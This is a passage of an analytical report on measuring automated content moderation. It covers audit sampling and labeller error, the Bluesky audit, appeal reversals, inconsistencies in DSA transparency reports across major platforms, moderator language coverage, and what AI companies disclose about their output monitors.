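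*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample at Pinterest in which each item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. With the same number of labels, this sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone. A small minimum weight gives even the safest-looking items a chance of selection. Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the prevalence estimate less precise. In a simulation, the most extreme setting made the interval around the estimate 2.9 times as wide as the standard one, because a few low-scoring items represented a very large number of views.

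### Auditors who don't know the verdict

All of these intervals account only for random sampling error and assume that the auditors label every item correctly. When harm is rare, even a careful auditor's mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If an auditor wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs will yield about 14 apparent misses, ten of them false. The company would then estimate 1,400 missed outputs instead of 400, and a recall of 45%.

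Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless items that the auditor wrongly calls harmful, and r is the share of harmful items that the auditor recognises. With a measured rate of 0.14%, an f of 0.1% and an r of 100%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.04%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the company believed that f was 0.12%, it would get 0.02% and conclude that only half as many harmful outputs had got through.

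Auditors' mistakes can be reduced by having two people label each item separately and a third settle disagreements. Rechecking only the items that the first auditor called harmful takes less work. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover any harm that the auditor overlooked. People overlook rare targets quite often, so the estimate of missed harm may be too low.

Auditors shouldn't see the software's verdict, because people tend to go along with it. Mixing blocked and released outputs in one queue helps conceal the verdict, since separate batches would reveal it even if the screen didn't show it. Mixing also makes harmful items less rare than in a batch of released outputs, which should help auditors notice them.

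The queue should also include some items with known answers. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, distinguish agreement among labellers from correctness, which they measure against experts' answers. If labellers disagree, the rule may be ambiguous or their training poor. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding of the rule, which double labelling alone wouldn't reveal. Pinterest deliberately includes many rare and unusual cases in its expert-labelled set, so a labeller's score on that set doesn't predict the error rate on ordinary content.

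The company should set the sample size and the counting rules before it sees any results. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the organisation being examined usually controls these choices, and that a smaller sample makes a bad result less likely to stand out.

A random sample of a chatbot's released replies consists mostly of private conversations that nobody had reason to suspect, and many users would object to strangers reading them. A company can have a model label the conversations instead, but then it needs another way to measure how often that model is wrong.

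### An outside audit of Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely sample the posts a platform allowed, because they don't know which posts it examined or what it decided. Bluesky is an exception, since it publishes its posts and moderation labels. An audit of Bluesky tests software and human reviewers together, because software applies most labels for sexual and graphic images, typically within seconds, while people apply others, such as "rude" and "threat", often more than a week later.

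ModerationBench is a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that researchers labelled for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, published in September 2026. They drew 1,000 posts at random from everything posted between March and December 2025 and another 1,000 from those that Bluesky had labelled. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts drawn from those Bluesky had labelled.

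Two of the researchers first tried out Bluesky's own definitions on 100 posts and agreed how to handle borderline cases. They then judged each post separately. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts, settled 21 of those by discussion and left the other ten to a third researcher. They disagreed on 163 posts in the labelled set, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. The kappa of 0.813 given earlier covers all 4,000 posts. But the researchers weren't professional moderators, and they finished the random set before starting on the others, so they may have known which posts Bluesky had labelled.

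The 83.7% comes from a sample with roughly equal numbers of posts from nine categories, so it isn't Bluesky's precision across everything it labels. The companion audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, gives the figures needed to correct for this. "Porn" makes up about 71% of the labels in those categories, and all 111 sampled posts with that label were unsafe. "Rude" makes up only 2%, and the researchers agreed with 51% of those labels. Weighting each category by its number of labels gives an overall precision of about 95%.

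The low figure for "rude" may be partly due to the audit method, because nearly all of those posts were replies and the researchers read each one without the surrounding conversation. They agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that started a conversation but only 72% of replies. An auditor who sees less context than the original reviewer did may count correct decisions as mistakes.

Bluesky's recall of 22%, mentioned earlier, is based on only 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, six of which Bluesky had labelled. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 42%. ModerationBench lists a recall of 12% for Bluesky in its comparison with AI models. That would match three out of 24 posts, so the comparison probably leaves out some of the 27.

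Of the 27 unsafe posts, 17 belonged to categories that people label, and Bluesky had caught none of them. It had caught six of the other ten, which belonged to categories that software labels. Moderators can't read every post and mostly see what users report, so they may miss most of the harm even if they judge well the posts they see.

The researchers also collected 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. Searching for similar posts is evidently an easy way to find harmful posts that Bluesky missed. But the percentage can't be used to estimate how many it misses overall, because the researchers chose these posts for their resemblance to known violations.

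Models may help auditors decide which posts to check. With Bluesky's full rules in its prompt, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts in the random set, about three times the share Bluesky itself found. But only 55% of the random posts it flagged were unsafe, so a company that used it in place of human auditors would need to correct for its mistakes.

### What a successful appeal proves

Appeals take less work than an audit because users point out the suspected mistakes. But users choose what to contest, and many never contest anything. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 3% of the rest, the platform receives 4,850 appeals. A perfect review would reverse 2,000 of them. The platform could then report that it reversed 41% of appeals, or that it restored 2% of the posts it removed, even though 5% of its removals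 were wrong.

If the appeal form were harder to find and only 10% of the wronged users appealed, the two figures would fall to 15% and 0.5%, even though the platform would have made just as many mistakes.

Successful appeals give a minimum count of wrongful removals because, as Agarwal and colleagues argue, a platform that reverses a removal is normally admitting that the removal was wrong. This minimum holds regardless of who chose to appeal. In their example, a platform sets a limit of 3% wrongful removals, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. The reversals alone show that it exceeded its limit, without any sampling. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversed removals weren't real mistakes, perhaps because users supplied new evidence or the rules had changed. The platform can test this by having reviewers re-examine a sample of successful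 appeals without knowing the outcome.

Appeals can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A small number of reversals may mean that the platform makes few mistakes, that few people appeal or that the appeal reviewers are strict. A platform can therefore improve its figures by granting fewer appeals, without making fewer mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, it can label a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. In the example with 100,000 removals, 95,150 were not appealed, and 3,000 of those were wrong.

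Harmful content that automated systems miss seldom leads to an appeal. A scammer whose post stays online has no reason to complain, and neither does someone who has obtained forbidden instructions from a chatbot. Even where users can contest a decision to leave a post up, someone first has to see the post, recognise the harm and report it.

A platform can still calculate a maximum for its recall from the user reports it later accepts. If it correctly removed a million posts and then, after user reports, removed another 140,000 that it had wrongly left up, its recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The million has to include every correct removal, however it was made, or the maximum will be too low. Agarwal and colleagues have worked out these limits in theory but haven't tested them on a platform's records.

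### Reversals in the EU and at TikTok

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the first two years of the DSA, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Platforms reported about 3.8 billion decisions for one six-month period in 2026 alone, so users contest only a small fraction, and the decisions they contest probably contain more mistakes than average. The 30% reversal rate is therefore not an error rate for all moderation decisions.

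Dividing reversals by all decisions, rather than by appealed decisions, gives a far smaller number, but that isn't an error rate either, because it counts every uncontested decision as correct. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 11% of the account bans that users appealed and 0.4% of all its bans.

TikTok restored 8.95 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online, and 8.36 million in the fourth, according to Business Cafe. These were 4.4% and 4.8% of the videos it removed in those quarters. It restored 8.84 million in the first quarter of 2026, again 4.8%, according to IT-Online.

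In a public response to criticism, TikTok (2026) cited its restoration of "fewer than 5%" of removed videos as data about its accuracy. But this figure leaves out wrongful removals that TikTok never discovered. If every restoration corrected a real mistake, at least about 4.8% of removals were wrongful, and the true share could have been much higher. This minimum is approximate, because some videos restored in one quarter may have been removed in the previous one.

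The press summaries also differ on what TikTok counts. Lanka Business Online and Business Cafe describe the videos as reinstated "after further review", which might include restorations that nobody requested. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* attributes restorations in Lebanon to successful appeals. In one quarter, TikTok removed 1,009,902 videos there and restored 23,953, equal to 2.4% of removals. That is about half the worldwide share, possibly only because users in Lebanon appeal less often. The worldwide totals don't separate the software's mistakes from people's.

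### Disputes before outside bodies

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission says they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few users go this far, and those who do are unusually determined, so the 52% is even less representative than the 30% for internal appeals.

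Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre makes a default decision when the platform doesn't send it the content. It counts these cases separately, so its headline overturn rate of 59% covers only the 2,907 cases in which it reviewed the content. If it counted default decisions as overturns, the rate would be 88%.

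Leaving out the default decisions is the better choice, but the remaining cases aren't a random sample. The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed posts. It saw the content in 591 of these cases and overturned the removal in 306 of them, or 52%. The platforms' error rate across all the cases could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every case the centre couldn't examine, to 84%, if they were wrong in all of those. This is another form of verification bias, and the platforms under review influence which decisions the centre can check.

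The 59% also combines very different disputes. The centre overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed about posts that platforms had left up, but only about a third of the few it could review about suspended accounts. Posts left up were most of the cases it reviewed, partly because the centre can view them through the user's link even if the platform sends nothing.

Organised groups submit many of these disputes, which makes missed harm more visible than in ordinary appeals. Three groups that work against hate speech account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. The centre sided with them in 68% of those cases, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, in 84%. Groups like these search for violations and have reason to submit the clearest ones. Their success is good evidence that platforms leave up hate speech in Slovak and other languages even after someone reports it, but it doesn't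 show what fraction of such posts they miss.

The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions about the three groups' disputes. If a platform leaves up a post that the centre decided should be removed, the platform doesn't include the mistake in its own count of reversed decisions.

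## What public reports and outside audits show

Most of what the public knows about automated moderation comes from the platforms' own reports. Under the DSA, every very large platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must fill in the same form twice a year and pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies with the law.

### What platforms have to report

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the form platforms use to report on their content moderation. Very large platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, and they have two months after each half-year to publish. They report how many measures were fully automated and how many involved no automation. Measures include removals, demotions, age limits and account suspensions. The platforms also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems,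 the number and outcome of users' complaints, and the number of moderators, in total and for each official EU language.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no minimum for any of these numbers. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources. It permits automated moderation as long as platforms are open about it.

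The form also requires a measure of how much harmful content users see, such as its percentage of all views. This is the report's best indication of missed harm, but it goes into a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters, where each platform can describe it differently. Platforms can choose whether to include information on how accurate their human reviewers are.

### What the instructions leave open

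The instructions define measures "solely taken by automated means" as those "solely processed by automated means", which does little to clarify the term. The other row is for measures "not processed by automated means". No row covers decisions involving both software and a person, although the Commission's public database has the value "partially automated" for them.

In the image-generator example, the classifier blocked 1,500 outputs on its own, and reviewers blocked another 250 that it had flagged. The owner would enter 1,500 as solely automated. For measures without automation, the owner could enter 250, because people made those decisions, or zero, because software had processed those outputs too. The automatic share calculated from these two rows would be 85.7% if the owner entered 250 and 100% if it entered zero.

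The form is also unclear about whether to count automated detections or automated decisions. One column is headed "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but the instruction for it is to count measures taken "solely using automated means". The image generator's owner would enter 1,750 if it followed the heading and 1,500 if it followed the instruction.

Precision and recall have no instructions of their own. A note on the free-text part of the report mentions "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". This wording makes sense for precision, but recall also depends on the harmful content that software did not remove, so a platform that took it literally would always report a recall of 100%. The instructions don't specify which content to sample, who should label it, or whether software "catches" a post by flagging it or only by removing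 it. Platforms have to describe their methods, so a careful reader may be able to find these details, but can't compare the numbers without them.

### Accuracy, precision and recall on eight platforms

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight social media platforms made using the new form. The table gives the platforms' overall figures from that study. The last column is calculated from the other three.

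| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
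| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

If a platform measured all three on the same set of items, they determine what fraction of that set broke the rules:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The fraction is mistakes per item divided by mistakes per violating item. Some results are rough because the platforms rounded their figures, but the differences are far too large for rounding to explain.

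YouTube's accuracy of 0.99 is compatible with its recall of 0.0015 because so few items break the rules. In a million items, about 10,800 would break them. The software would catch 16 of these, miss the rest and wrongly flag two or three harmless items. It would still classify 98.92% of all items correctly, the same share as a system that never flagged anything.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.0015 is much harder to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million measures against user content on its own initiative in the half-year. If software alone took half of them, the reported precision and recall would imply 8.6 billion violating items in a total of about 800 billion. That total is roughly 1,700 items for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly active accounts in the EU, most of which probably post little or nothing. So the 0.0015 is probably not recall across everything on YouTube.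 The company may have sampled only content that was still online, which would exclude nearly everything the software had removed. It may also have counted only a narrow kind of automatic removal, or made a mistake.

Facebook's figures are easier to accept. If 500 of 100,000 posts broke the rules, software with a recall of 0.52 would catch 260 and miss 240. With a precision of 0.96, it would also wrongly block about 11 harmless posts. Its accuracy would be 99.75%, which rounds to 1.00. Reviewers and user reports may have dealt with some of the 48% that the software missed, so not all of it necessarily stayed online. Facebook's recall is the second lowest in the table, but it may well describe ordinary posts better than most of the higher figures.

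Facebook's precision of 0.96 would mean that 4% of automatic removals were mistakes. Meta estimated that about one in ten removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake, but that estimate covers removals by people as well as software. If both figures applied to the same posts and software made half of the removals, 16% of the removals by people would have been mistakes. This calculation only illustrates how much the scope matters, because the two figures may also differ in region and method.

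Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures can't all come from a single set of decisions. Given its precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.88, even if every item broke the rules and after allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged several systems or measured each figure on a different sample.

For TikTok, X and Pinterest, the implied share of violating items is between 74% and 96%, far higher than in an ordinary feed. These platforms may have tested their software on content that someone had already flagged or removed. If so, verification bias inflates recall, as it did for the image generator. Averaging over many classifiers could also distort the implied share, so it doesn't prove how the platforms chose their samples. It is still a good reason not to conclude that TikTok's software catches nearly twice as much of the harm as Facebook's.

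Results by language could have shown where the software works badly. Only Facebook and Instagram gave them for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it did so because it generally doesn't track the language of content. Pinterest provided neither breakdown.

### TikTok's recall of 0.938

According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that in the same half-year its systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content "without human review", and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". TikTok entered the same two figures on the new form as its recall (0.938) and precision (0.976).

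The figures for precision match, as expected, because both measure the same thing. TikTok's 97.6% is a proper estimate if the company confirmed its decisions by labelling a random sample, but it is too high if the company counted every removal as correct unless a user successfully appealed.

Recall should normally be lower than the automatic share, because its denominator also includes violating posts that TikTok never found. If software correctly removed 938 posts, people correctly removed 62, and another 500 violating posts stayed up, the automatic share would be 93.8%, but the software's recall would be only 62.5%.

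The automatic share and recall would be equal only if TikTok missed nothing and removed nothing by mistake. They could also be almost equal if the company calculated recall from its removals alone. Suppose that 93.8% of removals were automatic, 97.6% of those were correct, and people made no mistakes. Across all removals, recall would then be 93.7% and accuracy 91.6%, close to the reported 93.8% and 91.8%. But the figures still differ slightly, and other methods could give similar results, so the close match does not establish that TikTok entered its automatic share as recall.

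The new form has changed what TikTok calls accuracy. In TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for the end of 2023, accuracy was the proportion of enforcement decisions on videos and ads that were "upheld or maintained", and error was the proportion overturned. Its automated systems had an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. For the first half of 2025, TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.2%. The drop to 91.8% in the next report probably reflects a different calculation. The older measure covered only posts TikTok had acted on, so harmful posts it missed couldn't lower the figure, which was closer to precision than to accuracy.

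The headline automatic share also leaves out most of TikTok's moderation measures. It covers about 112 million removals, while Trujillo and colleagues found 258.7 million measures taken on TikTok's own initiative in the company's report for the same period. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a centre in a Danish government ministry, found in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) that more than half of TikTok's measures restrict who can see a post.

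### Two records of the same decisions

Besides publishing half-yearly reports, platforms send a record of each decision, called a statement of reasons, to a Commission database. Since July 2025, the reports and the database have used the same categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents this as a way to check them against each other on a large scale.

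Trujillo and colleagues did so with all 630 million statements the eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The table compares the number of measures each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two columns should nearly match.

| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
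| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube (ads) | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

Late submissions explain at most some of the gaps. TikTok typically sent its statements 17.6 days after the decision, so some of December's decisions would appear in the database only in January. But late statements from June would have arrived in July and made up for many of them. A delay of a few weeks can't account for 90 million missing statements, let alone the absence of nearly all of YouTube's measures against user content.

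Meta's records of automation are also inconsistent. The company reports extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram, but marked none of its 237 million statements as fully automated. It may be using "partially automated" for decisions that other companies would call fully automated. Its statements make up 38% of the eight platforms' total, so relabelling half of them would raise the combined fully automated share by 19 percentage points without any change in moderation. Any overall automatic share calculated from the database, including the 43% at the beginning of this report, therefore depends on how a few large companies fill in one field.

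X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, yet it typically acted on content the same day users posted it. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. A person could act within a day, but X's statements have other oddities. Almost all of the roughly 218,000 concern synthetic media, and X submitted next to nothing for most of the first 56 days. The company's half-yearly report is far more complete. The researchers rated its quality 4.67 out of 5, tied with Meta's for the best score, and rated X's database records 1 out of 5, the worst. They suspect that separate teams produce the report and the records.

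Pinterest labelled 99% of its statements as cases that software hadn't detected but had partly decided, yet its report shows very high levels of fully automated decisions. The median decision came 372 days after the user posted the content. This delay could fit a system that rescans old images after a rule change, which would be hard to do by hand for 169 million items.

For advertisements on YouTube, the two sources' totals for measures taken are within 2% of each other, but their figures for how many were automatic differ greatly, even when partly automated decisions in the database count as automatic. Trujillo and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's h, which runs from 0 for equal proportions to about 3.14 for the largest possible difference. YouTube's ads scored 1.5, the same as a gap between 100% and 54% would. Because the totals nearly match, the sources probably define "automated"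 differently.

TikTok is the main exception. It labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated, fairly close to the proportion in its report, although the number of statements was much too low.

The database can still be useful for following one platform over time, if the platform doesn't change how it reports. The Danish study cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, after Meta relaxed its policies. Such a fall wouldn't necessarily change the automatic share, which would stay the same if automatic and human removals both fell by 74%.

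Under the new reporting rules, the number of notices about sexual abuse and exploitation of minors that Snapchat reports fell from 50,000 a month to about 100. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati attributes this drop to the new way of counting. It also found that the eight platforms had put about 240 million decisions into categories named "other", including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. These decisions can't be used to calculate the automatic share for each type of harm, because their type is unknown.

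### Moderators for each language

Platforms report moderators in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. They also report how many moderators understand each language at an upper intermediate level or better. A moderator who knows German, French and English counts once in the total and once under each language.

Adding up the number of moderators for each language counts some people more than once. The figure for a single language shows how many moderators are available, but not how much work they do in that language. A Danish speaker who spends an hour a week on Danish posts counts the same as one who reviews only Danish posts. Meta's figures for Spanish and Portuguese also include people who moderate content from outside the EU.

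Low numbers are still informative. The Danish study found that none of the eight platforms has moderators for all 24 languages. Facebook and Instagram share 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, but only three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 in 2023 to 11. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none.

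Meta has one Maltese-speaking moderator, so it can't have a person review Maltese posts around the clock, and that moderator would struggle to label enough posts to test the software. Estimating a harm rate of 1 in 100 to within 20% requires 9,500 labelled posts, which would take the moderator 53 working days at two minutes a post and six hours a day. Meta still reported precision and recall for every official language, so it would be useful to know how many Maltese posts those figures are based on.

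Companies can also revise these numbers after publication. Meta first reported six Danish-speaking moderators for the end of 2023, then raised this to 25 in an updated report. The rules allow such corrections if the company explains them and keeps the old version available. A reader comparing Meta's first figure with its latest would see a fourfold increase in Danish-speaking moderators, even though the actual number had not increased.

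### The yearly audit

Outsiders can find contradictions between two published records, but they need the platform's internal data to determine which is right. Trujillo and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to compare the reports and the database with that internal data. Auditors can make this comparison because Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to give them access to data and premises and to answer their questions.

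The audit covers all the main duties of a very large platform, including its half-yearly reports, its statements of reasons and its handling of complaints. The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the report isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the platform must then publish the audit report, its response and its assessment of the risks its service creates within three months of receiving the audit. The public version may leave out confidential information.

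An auditor could check the automatic share by taking 300 random decisions marked "solely automated" and searching the logs for human involvement. If none of the 300 showed any, the auditor could be 95% confident that the label was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Checking recall takes far more work, because the auditor would have to label a large random sample unless they relied on the company's labels.

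A platform could receive a positive audit opinion on its reporting even if its software works badly. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but sets no minimum recall, so a platform that correctly reported a recall of 0.0015 would meet its reporting duty. An auditor could also accept an unusual definition of recall and give a positive opinion on a number that most readers would misunderstand.

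The platform chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bars fees that depend on the result. It also bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Companies pay for audits of their accounts in much the same way, but accountants have long-established rules for what counts as revenue, while auditors of moderation work with instructions that don't define "solely automated".

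The market for these audits is also new. The audit firm KPMG counts 17 platforms and two search engines that had to be audited in the first year, 2023/24, and six more platforms the year after. Two of those six, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025. They may still have been on time, because a newly designated platform has four months to comply before its first audit year begins.

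### What AI companies disclose

The European Commission's list of very large services that publish DSA reports includes the search engine Bing and WhatsApp Channels, but no stand-alone chatbot. AI companies therefore mostly choose for themselves what to publish about how they moderate their models' replies.

AI companies publish test scores for their monitors, such as those in OpenAI's system cards. These scores are more useful in one respect than the recall figures in the Digital Services Act (DSA) reports, because OpenAI at least describes the kind of prompts it used. But a test score doesn't show how many real conversations the monitor blocked, how many of those blocks were wrong, or how often a person reviewed one.

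OpenAI and Anthropic also publish counts of some actions, mainly bans and reports to the authorities, but neither appears to publish an automatic share that could be compared with TikTok's. Such a figure would help explain counts like Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. If a person had spent two minutes on each ban, the work would have taken about 500 full-time reviewers the whole half-year. Software probably made most of the decisions, or people banned large groups of accounts at once, but the count doesn't show which.

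The automatic share for single replies would be close to 100% at any company, whatever the quality of its software, so the public would learn very little from it. Account bans are different because there is time for a person to review them first. The public could see whether human review prevents wrongful bans if companies reported how many bans software decided alone, how many a person reviewed first, and how many in each group were reversed.

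For replies, it would be more useful to publish the share of traffic that the monitor blocks, along with estimates of its false blocks and missed harm from random samples. Anthropic has published the share blocked by its Constitutional Classifiers. Estimating the errors requires someone to label ordinary conversations. Researchers did this for public posts on Bluesky, but outsiders can't do it for private chats, so the company would have to do it or give an auditor access.
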